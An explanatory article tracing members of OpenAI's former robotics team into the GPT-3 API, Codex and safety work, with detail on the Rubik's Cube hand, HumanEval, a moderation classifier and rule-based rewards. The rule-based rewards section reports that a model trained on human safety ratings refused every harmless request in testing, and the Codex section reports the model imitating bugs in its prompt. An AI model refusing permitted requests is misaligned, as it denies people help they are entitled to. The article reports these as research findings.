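# Where OpenAI's robotics researchers went inside the company after 2020

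## Why did OpenAI close its robotics team, and who was on it?

OpenAI had a robotics team from its early years until October 2020. The team's best-known project was Dactyl, a human-like robot hand that learned in simulation to turn a block (2018) and then to solve a Rubik's Cube (2019). After OpenAI gave up robotics, the researchers who stayed took up other projects, and some rose to senior positions. Peter Welinder, Wojciech Zaremba, Matthias Plappert, Lilian Weng, Jerry Tworek and Bob McGrew all worked on the hand. Between them, they later ran the GPT-3 API, which gives outside developers paid access to the GPT-3 language model; built Codex, a family of models trained on computer code; led safety work; and trained the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. Judging by their careers, what the team learned from training robots on a large scale may have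 carried over to language models, but this is harder to establish than the moves between projects.

### The robot hand

The team wanted to build general-purpose robots that could do many of the things people do outside a factory. It used reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program acts, gets a score for the result, and is trained to make high-scoring actions more likely. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) gave the program points for bringing the cube closer to a target position, five more for reaching it, and a penalty of 20 for dropping it.

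Welinder, then robotics lead, explained why the team chose a hand in *Peter Welinder — Deep Reinforcement Learning and Robotics*, an episode of Gradient Dissent, the software company Weights & Biases' podcast. The team began by stacking blocks with a simple arm and a two-fingered gripper, then asked people at a robotics conference what the hardest problem in the field was. The most common answers were robots with many joints, and tasks that require handling objects through contact. A hand holding a Rubik's Cube involves both. In hindsight, Welinder was not sure how smart it had been to start with such a hard problem.

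RL needs far more attempts than a physical hand can survive. An untrained program pushes every motor to full speed in different directions, and Welinder recalled that within the hour a thumb or little finger would be hanging by a thread. Repairs could take a month. So the team trained the program in a physics simulator, where dropping the cube does no damage and many copies of the hand can practise at once. No simulator matches a real hand exactly, so the researchers kept varying the simulated world (the size and weight of the cube, the friction of the fingers) to teach the program to adjust to unfamiliar conditions, including real ones. Over several months the program gathered roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience, using 64 graphics processors and 920 further machines with 32 processor cores each.

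According to OpenAI's announcement, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), work began in May 2017 and the simulated hand solved the cube that July. The real hand took until October 2019.

OpenAI reported that the hand succeeded 60% of the time, and 20% of the time on the hardest scrambles. Those figures come from only ten trials, which Akkaya and colleagues ran with the same scrambling sequence each time. The hand started with a solved cube and tried to scramble it, which is as difficult as solving it and easier to set up. The full sequence took 26 turns of a face and 17 flips of the whole cube. The hand completed it in two trials and got at least halfway in six. The 60% is the share of trials that got at least halfway, and OpenAI described it as the success rate on scrambles that need 15 turns.

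The cube in these trials also contained sensors that measured how far each face had turned, while cameras tracked its position. With cameras alone, the hand got halfway twice and never finished. Standard software worked out the sequence of moves, and the neural network carried them out.

A program that had never practiced in the physical world had handled a real cube. OpenAI wrote that it was excited to push forward, and Welinder said afterward that the team believed in its approach more than ever.

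### When the team closed

Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI and the head of the team, made the closure public on the same podcast. "I disbanded the robotics team," he told the host, Lukas Biewald, in Gradient Dissent's *What could make AI conscious?*. Biewald's listing of the episode, *Wojciech Zaremba — What Could Make AI Conscious?* (2021), is dated 3 June 2021. Zaremba gave no date for the closure, saying only that it was recent.

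The press reported the remark in July. A spokesperson then told the technology news site VentureBeat that OpenAI had decided "last October" (2020) to end its robotics research and refocus the team on other projects.

Many later accounts give the wrong year for the closure, and early coverage helps explain why. Oitzman (2021), in *OpenAI abandons robotics research*, wrote on 20 July 2021 that the company had "recently disbanded" the team. Oitzman (2024), in *OpenAI is restarting its robotics research group*, then dated the shutdown to July 2021. Wodecki (2024), in *OpenAI Revives Robotics Projects Following 2021 Shutdown*, gave 2021 in the headline but 2020 a few lines later. *Bye Bye Bots*, a newsletter item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, had the correct month from the start.

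OpenAI closed the team after opening the GPT-3 API in June 2020 and before GitHub launched Copilot, a programming assistant that runs on a Codex model, in June 2021. The incorrect date is nine months too late, which makes the closure look like a response to Copilot.

### The reasons

Zaremba made the decision himself and said it was hard. He mainly blamed a shortage of data. He said that OpenAI's methods worked extremely well and that many fields had plenty of data, but robotics did not. The team had tried to get around this by having its robots generate their own data through practice, and had at first expected that approach to take it very far.

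By 2021 Zaremba thought pre-training was a more efficient route to intelligence. Pre-training means training a model to predict the next piece of text on a very large body of writing, before any specialised training. The model builds up internal representations that let it attempt many tasks straight away. Zaremba said pre-training gives a model "100X cheaper IQ points", with other techniques to follow. He offered no measurement for the figure, which is best read as "far more efficient". Robotics had no comparable body of data to pre-train on.

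Video might have filled the gap, and Zaremba believed a model with a powerful understanding of video would be much easier to train to handle objects. But a word conveys a lot of information in a few bits, while several frames of video, each a few hundred pixels across, take orders of magnitude more computing power to process. Such a model would probably also be so large that running it fast enough to control a robot would be difficult. He did not call any of these obstacles fatal, but he preferred fields with one or two open problems, and robotics had several at once.

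The deciding factor was OpenAI's mission to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn any task a human can. Zaremba still believed in the team's approach and thought a robotics company would have continued it. Asked what he would do if he ran one, he said he would hire plenty of people, collect a million recorded robot movements and train a model on them. This plan fits his diagnosis, since it starts with the data. He would also rely more on supervised learning, which is learning from examples with known answers, than on RL.

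OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had found that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model trained on people's preferences provides the score, led to faster progress in its RL research. Zaremba mentioned an early use of human feedback at OpenAI, which was to teach a model whether a summary of a text was good or bad. The spokesperson's reason differs from Zaremba's, which was about what robots lacked, but the two are compatible because language models go through pre-training before RLHF begins.

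VentureBeat itself suggested that the closure might reflect economic realities. It noted that robotics is expensive, that the robot maker Rethink Robotics had shut down, and that Boston Dynamics had passed from one owner to another. The rival laboratory DeepMind had moved towards work with commercial uses, and Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI and taken an exclusive licence to GPT-3. This evidence is circumstantial, and neither Zaremba nor the spokesperson gave cost as a reason.

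A later remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, lends the idea some support. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating* quotes a 2026 interview in which he recalled that, when GPT-3 took off, OpenAI shut down "many projects that were working well like robotics" to concentrate. By his account, robotics lost out to other work in competition for the company's resources. That is a kind of cost, but it does not show that OpenAI was short of money or wanted quicker revenue. Altman was also speaking more than five years after the event, while defending the closure of another project, the video app Sora. Zaremba's account deserves more weight because he made the decision and described it within eight months.

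The Decoder reports that OpenAI has been rebuilding a robotics team since January 2025 and that, according to Altman, the team grew out of a research programme on simulating the world, which also absorbed the Sora team. In 2021 Zaremba named two ways robotics could take off, large-scale data collection and powerful video models, and the new team's origins look closer to the second.

### Who was on the team

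The Rubik's Cube paper (Akkaya and colleagues) lists 18 authors, describes them as "the entire OpenAI Robotics team", and records who did what. The right-hand column below marks those who also appear on *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues, 2021), a second paper by the whole team.

| Researcher | Main work on the Rubik's Cube project | On the January 2021 paper |
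|---|---|---|
| Ilge Akkaya | RL training, robot software | Yes |
| Marcin Andrychowicz | Method for varying the simulation, RL training, research direction | No |
| Maciek Chociej | Vision, robot software | No |
| Mateusz Litwin | Robot model, robot software, infrastructure | No |
| Bob McGrew | Research direction | No |
| Alex Paino | Vision | Yes |
| Arthur Petron | Physical robot, robot software | Yes |
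| Matthias Plappert | Method for varying the simulation, RL training, research direction | Yes |
| Glenn Powell | Robot software, infrastructure | No |
| Raphael Ribas | Method for varying the simulation, RL training | No |
| Jonas Schneider | Physical robot, infrastructure, research direction | No |
| Nikolas Tezak | RL training | No |
| Jerry Tworek | RL training, simulated model of the cube | No |
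| Peter Welinder | Vision, robot software, research direction | Yes |
| Lilian Weng | Vision, robot software | Yes |
| Qiming Yuan | Vision, robot software | Yes |
| Wojciech Zaremba | Team leader, research direction | Yes |
| Lei Zhang | RL training | No |

The 2021 paper extended the idea of self-generated data. A program called Alice uses a simulated robot arm to rearrange objects on a table, and a second program, Bob, must reproduce the arrangement from the same starting point. Alice scores when Bob fails, so the goals get harder as Bob improves. This taught Bob to stack blocks and set a table without training on those tasks, but only in simulation.

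Plappert and colleagues wrote in their paper that they planned to move on to physical robots. The paper is dated three months after OpenAI decided to stop, so they probably wrote that passage earlier, and the author list is a fair guide to the team shortly before it closed. Of the 15 people listed, eight also appear on the Rubik's Cube paper and seven are new: Raul Sampedro, Tao Xu, Vineet Kosaraju, Ruben D'Sa, Henrique Ponde de Oliveira Pinto, Hyeonwoo Noh and Casey Chu. Akkaya, Plappert and Zaremba managed the group.

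Ten of the original 18 had therefore left the robotics team by then, though not necessarily OpenAI. Tworek and McGrew are missing from the later list but stayed at the company for years. They seem to have moved to other work before the closure, and not because of it.

The six people with the best-known later careers make up a third of the 2019 roster, and they are well known because they did well. Others left OpenAI altogether. Schneider worked there from 2016 to 2019, according to the start-up news site Sifted. He co-founded the robotics team and led its software engineering, and a few months after leaving he founded Daedalus, a German company that automates the manufacture of precision parts. Josh Tobin left the team even earlier. He was the first author of a 2017 paper on varying simulations so that what a network learns will transfer to the real world, and he co-wrote the paper on the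 block-turning hand, but he is not one of the 18 people who signed the Rubik's Cube paper. Andrychowicz helped set the direction of the Rubik's Cube project. He had left the team by 2021, since he is absent from that year's list, but the list doesn't show whether he had also left the company.

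## Who moved to the GPT-3 API, Codex and Copilot, and what did they do there?

OpenAI already had other work for its roboticists when it closed their team in October 2020. The GPT-3 API was open, and researchers had collected the training data for Codex in May. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, July 2021) described the first Codex models, and eight of its 58 authors had also co-written the Rubik's Cube paper. Three of the eight, Jerry Tworek, Nikolas Tezak and Bob McGrew, seem to have left robotics before the team closed. Peter Welinder had probably begun work on the API by then too.

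### Welinder and the GPT-3 API

Welinder has talked about his move in interviews without dating it. In Weights & Biases' *Peter & Boris*, a podcast episode from early 2022, he recalled that OpenAI's first results with GPT-3 showed that the model could be useful outside the laboratory. In *Fireside Chat with Peter Welinder*, Karayev (2023) summarised a later interview in which Welinder said that his team showed the API to hundreds of companies and eventually found ten launch partners. Those demonstrations must have come before the launch in June 2020, so he was very likely working on the API months before robotics closed, although he may have been speaking for OpenAI as a whole. His name on the robotics team's January 2021 paper doesn't settle when he moved, since it could reflect earlier research.

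He said he had always cared more about what research was for than about research itself. The robot hand ended up as "a really cool demo", and even a reliable hand would have been a very expensive way to solve a Rubik's Cube. GPT-3, by contrast, could translate, summarise and answer questions.

That flexibility made it hard to decide what to sell. According to Karayev, Welinder's team considered a translation system, a writing assistant and a chatbot before settling on an API, which let outside developers decide what products to build.

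The model also produced text too slowly. Researchers had cared about training speed and hardly at all about how fast a trained model ran. Welinder recalled that OpenAI made the model about 200 times faster in the first few months after a customer began using a prototype.

GPT-3 was also unreliable. Welinder estimated that it did the right thing 30–50% of the time on some tasks. With its predecessor, GPT-2, perhaps one result in 20 had looked good. A success rate of a third made GPT-3 useless for some products, but it was enough for the copywriting tools that several early customers sold. These tools produced perhaps five descriptions of a shoe and let the user choose one.

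Users also had to learn how to phrase a request. The original GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, so someone who wanted a good recipe had to start writing in the style of a cookbook or food blog. Andrew Mayne, a novelist and programmer, was so good at this that OpenAI staff called him "the prompt whisperer". Innocent prompts could also produce dark or biased text. OpenAI responded with InstructGPT, a set of models trained to follow instructions, which became the API's default in early 2022.

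Customers who needed higher accuracy could fine-tune GPT-3 on their own examples. At first they were effectively renting graphics processors by the hour, which made experimenting expensive. OpenAI's engineers later found ways to store and load many customised models on shared machines, so customers paid only for the text they processed.

By the time of the 2022 interview, Welinder was vice president of product and partnerships and ran the commercial side of GPT-3, Codex and OpenAI's work on Copilot. He said the job was quite different from research. In robotics he had to invent ways to measure progress towards a distant goal, whereas customers now told him directly when something was too slow or didn't work. He still held the post in May 2023.

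His next known job was in hardware. In May 2025 OpenAI announced it was buying io, a start-up founded by the former Apple designer Jony Ive to make consumer devices. Axios' *OpenAI's big hardware bet* reported that Welinder would lead io's 55 staff once they joined OpenAI. Caitlin Kalinowski, whom OpenAI had hired in late 2024 as it relaunched a hardware and robotics team, would report to him instead of Sam Altman. This seems to have put at least some of OpenAI's new robotics work under a member of the old team.

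The hardware group had more than 400 employees by July 2026, according to *Sam Altman and Jony Ive formed a dream team to reinvent hardware* (Forlini and Herrera, 2026). The long article names Tang Tan as chief hardware officer and doesn't mention Welinder. He may still have been in the group, but his latest confirmed role is the one he was appointed to in May 2025.

### How Codex and Copilot began

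Wojciech Zaremba, who had led the robotics team, said in a 2021 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he was directly managing the Codex and language teams.

Zaremba says Codex began when OpenAI noticed that GPT-3, though trained on general text, could write very simple programs, such as a function that adds two numbers. He and his colleagues decided they "might as well just go full steam ahead" and build a model that was good at programming, which they did all day themselves.

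Code offered the plentiful training data that robotics had lacked. A computer can also run a program and check the result, while judging ordinary prose usually takes a person. Zaremba therefore expected that improving a code model would be easier to automate.

OpenAI wanted to be sure the models were useful, so it worked with GitHub on a first product, Copilot. Copilot could suggest ten lines of code, often from a comment describing what should come next, while earlier tools could suggest only a few characters or a line. Zaremba said that when he asked for some data to be smoothed in his own work, the model used a function from a standard library that he hadn't known existed. OpenAI also experimented with other uses, including turning a request for a meeting into code that controls a calendar.

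Thomas Dohmke, later GitHub's chief executive, first saw an early version of Codex on a video call during the 2020 lockdown, he told a 2024 conference run by AI Engineer. His colleagues dictated requests, and the model wrote JavaScript and then Python. Forward Future's *Thomas Dohmke on the Future of Coding Agents and Just-in-Time Software* places his shift from doubt to conviction in the summer of 2020. Anyone who came over from robotics in October therefore joined a project that was already running.

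### How OpenAI trained Codex

Chen and colleagues collected 179 gigabytes of Python code from 54 million public repositories (collections of project files) on GitHub, leaving out duplicates and files of a megabyte or more. They then removed files that looked machine-generated, had very long lines or contained few letters and digits, which left 159 gigabytes.

They used this code to fine-tune models from the GPT-3 family. The largest had 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), compared with 175 billion in the full GPT-3. The models still learned to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and they trained on 100 billion tokens. GPT-3's vocabulary represented the long runs of spaces in programs inefficiently, so the researchers added tokens for runs of different lengths. This cut the number of tokens needed to represent the code by about 30%.

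The researchers were surprised that starting from a GPT model gave no better results than starting from scratch. They thought this might be because they had so much code to train on. Starting from GPT did make training faster, so they kept doing it.

The resulting model had been trained on many kinds of file, including scripts, settings and stored data, but the researchers wanted it to write single functions from a description. They collected about 10,000 problems from programming contests and interview-preparation sites, and about 40,000 more from open-source projects. They had Codex attempt each problem 100 times and discarded any it never solved, which they judged either ambiguous or too hard. They then trained the model further on correct solutions to the rest and called the new version Codex-S.

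None of this work used reinforcement learning, so the former roboticists were not directly reusing the method that had trained the robot hand. Chen and colleagues mentioned RL from human feedback only as a possibility for later, and suggested that automated tests could help provide the score.

### How they tested it

Chen and colleagues graded programs by running them rather than comparing them with a model answer, since two programs can look quite different and do the same thing. They wrote 164 problems by hand, because the training data already contained solutions to many published ones, and named the set HumanEval. Each problem gives the name and inputs of a Python function and a description of what it should do. There are an average of 7.7 unit tests per problem, which are short checks that the function returns the right output.

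The problems vary a lot in difficulty. The 12-billion-parameter Codex succeeded on about 90% of attempts when it had to add one to every number in a list, 17% when it had to add up the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.5% on a problem that involved decoding a scrambled string of text.

A model may fail once and succeed on another try, so the researchers reported a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Simply making k attempts at each problem gives a noisy estimate. They generated a larger number of attempts, n, counted the correct ones, c, and calculated:

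pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that k attempts, picked at random from the n, are all wrong. Subtracting it from 1 gives the probability that at least one is right. The final score is the average of this probability over all problems.

Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at a problem and three are correct. There are C(20, 5) = 15,504 ways to pick five attempts, and C(17, 5) = 6,188 of them contain only wrong answers, so pass@5 is 1 − 6,188/15,504, or about 0.60. Chen and colleagues used this formula with 200 attempts per problem. They showed that it avoids the underestimate produced, on average, by a simpler calculation, which here uses the success rate of 3/20 to get 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 0.56.

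The table shows their main results alongside those of some models from other groups. GPT-Neo and GPT-J were freely available language models whose training data included some code, and Tabnine sold a code-completion tool.

| Model | Solved with one attempt | Solved within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Tabnine | 2.6% | 7.6% |
| GPT-Neo (2.7 billion parameters) | 6.4% | 21.4% |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 11.6% | 27.7% |
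| Codex (300 million) | 13.2% | 36.3% |
| Codex (12 billion) | 28.8% | 72.3% |
| Codex-S (12 billion) | 37.7% | 77.5% |

GPT-3 solved none of the problems with one attempt at each. A Codex model with 300 million parameters did slightly better than GPT-J, which was 20 times larger, so training on code mattered a lot. The abstract gives 70.2% instead of 72.3% for the large Codex model with 100 attempts.

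The scores in the right-hand column are a little generous, because they depend on having tests to pick out the correct answer. A programmer using Copilot usually wants one suggestion and has no tests ready. Codex-S solved 44.5% of the problems when the researchers chose the attempt to which it had given the highest average probability per token.

Chen and colleagues tested Codex on artificial problems that strung together simple steps, such as converting text to lower case and then removing every third character. Each extra step cut the success rate by a factor of two or three. On the hardest contest problems in another test set, APPS, Codex solved only about 3% even with 1,000 attempts at each. They expected a strong student to do better than Codex after one introductory course.

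They also found that Codex wrote worse code when the prompt contained examples with subtle bugs, and that telling it to write correct code helped only a little. The drop in quality was greater for larger models. They called this misalignment because the model could write better code but imitated the mistakes in the prompt.

These scores are out of date. The 2021 model struggled with a function that had several steps, but in May 2025 OpenAI reused the Codex name for an agent that can change a whole project and submit the changes for review. In *61 posts tagged “codex”* (2026), the developer Simon Willison described having Codex, running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, build a complete web application for viewing and editing files. He also quoted Karel D'Oosterlinck, who uses Codex for his research at OpenAI. When D'Oosterlinck wants to try something in unfamiliar code, the agent reads colleagues' discussions,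 gathers their experimental changes, writes notes and sets up the experiment.

### The roboticists on the Codex paper

The Codex paper marks six of its authors as equal contributors but, unlike the Rubik's Cube paper, does not otherwise describe who did what. The exact roles in Codex of most of the eight people listed on both papers are therefore unknown.

| Researcher | Known part in Codex |
|---|---|
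| Jerry Tworek | Equal contributor; by his own account, trained the first Copilot model |
| Qiming Yuan | Equal contributor |
| Wojciech Zaremba | Managed the Codex team |
| Peter Welinder | Ran the product side |
| Matthias Plappert | Not stated |
| Alex Paino | Not stated |
| Nikolas Tezak | Not stated |
| Bob McGrew | Not stated |

The overlap is larger if it includes people who joined the robotics team after the Rubik's Cube project. Henrique Ponde de Oliveira Pinto, a newcomer on the January 2021 robotics paper, is another of the six equal contributors on Codex, so three of the six had worked on robots at OpenAI. Alex Ray, also a Codex author, isn't on the Rubik's Cube paper or the January 2021 one, but co-wrote a robotics paper with Plappert, Welinder, McGrew and Zaremba in 2018.

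Most of the Codex authors had no known connection to the robotics team. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman's website lists the API and the training of Codex among his projects. GitHub's staff did much of the product work on Copilot. One of them, Eddie Aftandilian, writes on GitHub Next's *Our Team* page that he joined in March 2021 and helped take Copilot from a research prototype to general release.

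Before Codex, Mateusz Litwin, another member of the Rubik's Cube team, co-wrote the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3. Lilian Weng is not listed as an author of the Codex paper.

Jerry Tworek makes the largest individual claim. He writes in *Jerry Tworek's Homepage* that he started OpenAI's research into training large language models on code, "conducted all stages of research and trained the model that powered GitHub Copilot", and was the primary contributor to the Codex models that OpenAI released to developers in August 2021. The text survives in a copy at an address that isn't his, so it is somewhat weaker evidence than the original would be.

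Tworek is the Codex paper's second author, an equal contributor and one of its four named contacts, which suggests he had a leading role. The paper can't confirm the claim about Copilot, because Chen and colleagues wrote that Copilot ran on a separate production version of Codex and didn't say who trained it. Five other people are marked as equal contributors, so "all stages" probably means that Tworek took part in every stage, not that he worked alone. His account is also compatible with Zaremba's, since Tworek was describing his own research and Zaremba the decisions of a team he managed.

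Plappert's part in Codex is much harder to establish. He is listed 29th in the Codex paper's author list, without an equal-contributor mark. On his GitHub profile, he describes himself as a research scientist in Berlin and lists robotics, RL, large language models and code synthesis (getting computers to write programs) among his interests. These interests are consistent with work on Codex but don't show what he did.

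Plappert was one of the robotics group's three managers on its last paper, so he probably stayed until the group closed or close to it. That would have given him about nine months on Codex before the Codex paper appeared. He already had some experience with language. dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists a 2018 article in which he and two co-authors used neural networks to translate between human movements and written descriptions of them. The profile names no employer and gives no dates, so his later path is unclear.

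## How did former robotics researchers come to lead safety work?

Two members of the robot-hand team later took senior safety jobs. Lilian Weng worked on OpenAI's products, running research for API customers, and then built up Safety Systems, the team that works on the safety of deployed models. Wojciech Zaremba, who had led the robotics team, went on to manage the Codex and language teams. He did not take a full-time safety post until 2026, when he moved to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

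### Weng's route from robots to safety

Weng joined the robotics team in 2018 and spent two years on the Rubik's Cube project, according to AiNews's summary of her November 2024 farewell post. In 2021, after the team closed, she set up a group for applied research on language models.

By her account, this group built the first versions of three tools for API customers. One let them fine-tune a model on their own examples. Another turned text into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for passages with similar meanings, so that software could search by meaning instead of exact words. She came into safety work through the third, a moderation tool that flagged harmful text. OpenAI wanted the tool to check whether its models were producing content that its policies banned, and some customers wanted it to protect their brands.

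After OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, Weng began leading the Safety Systems team. She became a vice president in 2024, and the team had more than 80 people when she left that November. Two papers she co-wrote show what the work involved.

### The moderation classifier

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2022) describes the model behind the moderation tool. Weng is one of three authors marked as equal contributors, so she probably did much of the research herself.

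The researchers replaced the last layer of a small GPT model, which normally predicts the next token, with eight outputs that each give the probability that a text belongs to one category. Five categories are broad: sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. The other three cover the most severe cases: sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and extremely graphic violence. The definitions exempt some text on the same subjects, such as sex education or hate speech quoted by someone discussing it.

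Harmful text was rare in ordinary use. Only 0.04% of the user prompts the researchers sampled involved self-harm, and 0.017% contained hateful threats, so they started by having GPT-3 write examples, such as a teenager's forum post about a friend who had hurt herself.

People then labelled real traffic from the API. The researchers held regular sessions to settle borderline cases and rewrote the instructions afterwards. They couldn't judge the labellers by overall accuracy, because someone who marked everything as harmless would almost always be right. For each category, they checked ten texts that labellers had marked as harmful and ten that the model scored as probably harmful. They also split the training data in half, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other. When a model's score conflicted with a label, they treated the label as suspect. They audited a sample of these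 labels, and if more than 30% were wrong, they had the whole group relabelled.

In active learning, the researchers used the current model to choose which texts people should label next. They drew some texts at random and selected others with high scores for a harmful category or scores near 0.5, where the model was least certain. In a test that started with 6,000 public examples, they ran three rounds, picking about 2,000 texts from 500,000 in each. About 40% of the texts chosen this way were harmful in some respect, compared with 3.4% of texts chosen at random.

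Real traffic mattered because models trained on public data did badly on it. API prompts were longer than the tweets and Wikipedia comments in public collections and often contained several worked examples. Weng had faced a similar problem in robotics, where her vision work had to carry over from simulated images to a real hand, although Markov and colleagues don't make the comparison. They trained the classifier to represent public and API text so similarly that a second network couldn't tell them apart. This helped a lot when they had only public labels, but most of the benefit disappeared once they had 60,000 labelled examples from the API.

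The researchers compared their classifier with Perspective API, an existing tool for detecting toxic comments, using the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful texts that are flagged. The area combines the two across every flagging threshold, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

| Test | Perspective API | OpenAI's classifier |
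|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test set: hateful content | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| OpenAI's test set: violence | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| OpenAI's test set: self-harm | No such category | 0.81 |
| Posts from the Stormfront forum: hate | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Tweets (TweetEval): hate | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Jigsaw comments: threats | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Jigsaw comments: toxic | 0.98 | 0.93 |

OpenAI's classifier had its largest leads on OpenAI's own test set, which followed OpenAI's definitions. Perspective did better on most of the comments from Jigsaw, which makes it, even though OpenAI's classifier had trained on half of Jigsaw's training data. The Jigsaw categories in the table only roughly match OpenAI's. The hate-speech results on Stormfront and Twitter are the fairest evidence of an improvement, but OpenAI's lead was small on both.

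The classifier also picked up false patterns from its training data. An early version treated the phrase "all immigrants" as hateful, probably because 17 of the 21 training examples containing it were hateful. The researchers added 69,000 examples built from templates, in which the same insult could be aimed at an ethnic group or at an object such as a blanket. This raised the classifier's score for detecting hateful content in real traffic from 0.42 to 0.55, before they added any labelled API data. The finished model could still give a higher hate score to text containing the word "gay" and a higher sexual score to text containing "her". Only about 5% of its training examples were in languages other than English.

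### Rule-based rewards

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar et al., 2024) is about training a chatbot to respond to harmful requests, which the classifier could only detect. Mu and Helyar are the equal contributors, and Weng is last of the ten authors. Last place often goes to the senior researcher, which would fit her job as head of Safety Systems, but the paper doesn't describe her part.

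OpenAI had been using RLHF, with a reward model trained on people's ratings of answers. Because the instructions were vague, some raters preferred answers about self-harm that gave an American hotline number, which is no use to people elsewhere. The first model that the researchers trained on human safety ratings refused every harmless request in their test. The raters had provided too few examples of bad refusals, so the reward model scored a needless refusal almost as highly as a helpful answer. Safety ratings made up only 1% of the reward model's data, but that was enough to cause this problem. The researchers had to add examples of bad refusals by hand.

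They instead put the rules directly into the reward. They first wrote a policy that assigned each kind of request one of three responses: a brief refusal, a sympathetic refusal (for someone who talks about harming themselves, for example) or a full answer. They then broke good and bad behaviour down into true-or-false statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response is judgmental". Another language model, the grader, estimated the probability that each statement was true of an answer. Further rules ranked combinations of these statements. For a request that the model should refuse, a polite refusal ranked above a judgmental one, and both ranked above compliance.

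The total reward adds these estimates to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

Each φ is a probability based on the grader's estimates, and each w is a weight that sets how much it counts. To find the weights, the researchers had a model write four answers to each prompt. For a request that called for a refusal, these might be one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one harmful answer. They then compared the answers in pairs and chose weights that made the following penalty as small as possible on average:

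max(0, 1 + reward of the worse answer − reward of the better answer)

The penalty disappears only when the better answer scores at least one point higher. Suppose the helpfulness model gives a harmful answer 2 points and a polite refusal 1.5. The penalty is 1 + 2 − 1.5 = 1.5. If the rules add a point to the refusal and take one from the harmful answer, the scores become 2.5 and 1, and the penalty falls to zero.

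Each type of response had only about 20 weights, so a laptop could fit them in a couple of minutes. The researchers labelled just 518 answers by hand to check and improve the grader's instructions. They then trained the chatbot on the total reward with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm.

The robot hand's reward had also come from explicit rules, but a simulator records every drop of the cube exactly, while the grader could misjudge a piece of text. The largest grader judged 93.6% of statements correctly and the smallest only 43.8%.

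Mu and colleagues compared three large models. The first three columns of results come from researchers on the team, who judged the answers without knowing which model had written them. The F1 score combines the two percentages before it and falls sharply if either is low. The last column comes from an automated check of answers to 790 unsafe prompts from real users.

| Safety training | Answers without banned content | Harmless requests answered | F1 score | Answers without banned content, unsafe prompts only |
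|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 | 69.3% |
| Human ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 | 99.8% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 | 96.0% |

The rules best balanced safety against needless refusals, but human ratings produced the safest model. The F1 score in Mu and colleagues' abstract doesn't show this because it counts a needless refusal as equal to a harmful answer. It even ranks the model with no safety training above the one trained on human ratings. The automated check used the team's own statements, but Llama Guard 2, a separate classifier, also rated the model trained on human ratings as safer, by 98.8% to 95.2%.

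The method suits behaviour that is easy to describe in rules. Mu and colleagues expected it to work less well for judging an essay. They also warned that replacing people with a grader reduces human supervision and could amplify the grader's biases.

OpenAI wrote in *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* that it had used the method since the launch of GPT-4 and planned to keep using it. Both tools have since changed or gained successors. In September 2024, OpenAI released a new moderation model, based on GPT-4o, that can check images as well as text. With GPT-5 in 2025, it introduced safe-completion training, which focuses on whether the answer is safe instead of making the model choose between complying and refusing. *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user asking how much energy it takes to ignite a firework, which could be for a holiday display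 or a bomb. OpenAI reported that the new training made models both safer and more helpful than training them to refuse. OpenAI may still use rule-based rewards in this process.

### The departures of 2024

Many of OpenAI's safety researchers left in the same year as Weng. Jan Leike, who co-led the superalignment team's work on controlling AI far more intelligent than people, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, who left in April, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people had been working on the safety of AGI and only about 16 remained. He thought those leaving were "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products.

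Miles Brundage, the senior adviser on preparing for AGI, left in October, and OpenAI disbanded his team. He mainly wanted more freedom to work on problems that affect the whole industry, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*.

Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI* listed Weng among the safety departures. She said she was leaving because she was ready to "reset and explore something new". She wrote that she had "extremely high confidence" that Safety Systems would continue to thrive, but didn't answer the critics directly. In his reply to Leike, Sam Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

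The criticism could still be right even though Safety Systems grew. Weng's team worked on models that OpenAI was selling or about to sell, while Leike and Kokotajlo were worried about much more powerful systems. OpenAI could have expanded the first kind of work and neglected the second. That would fit the complaint that products came first, though it would also mean the company was investing heavily in some kinds of safety.

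### Weng's return to OpenAI

Weng next helped Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, found Thinking Machines Lab. The start-up raised about $2 billion in July 2025. By May 2026, 13 of its 42 founding members had left, including three of the six co-founders, The Next Web reported in *She left the AI race over her health*.

Weng stepped down in late July 2026. She wrote that she had been ill more often in the previous seven months than ever before, and that the stress and workload had gone "beyond what my health can sustain physically". She had tried to rest while the company prepared its first open-weight model, Inkling, but felt guilty about resting. She wanted a more predictable job with a narrower scope.

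Within two days she returned to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, which means using AI to build better AI. The Next Web thought this was an odd choice for someone who wanted a calmer job, although a researcher may well have a lighter workload than a co-founder.

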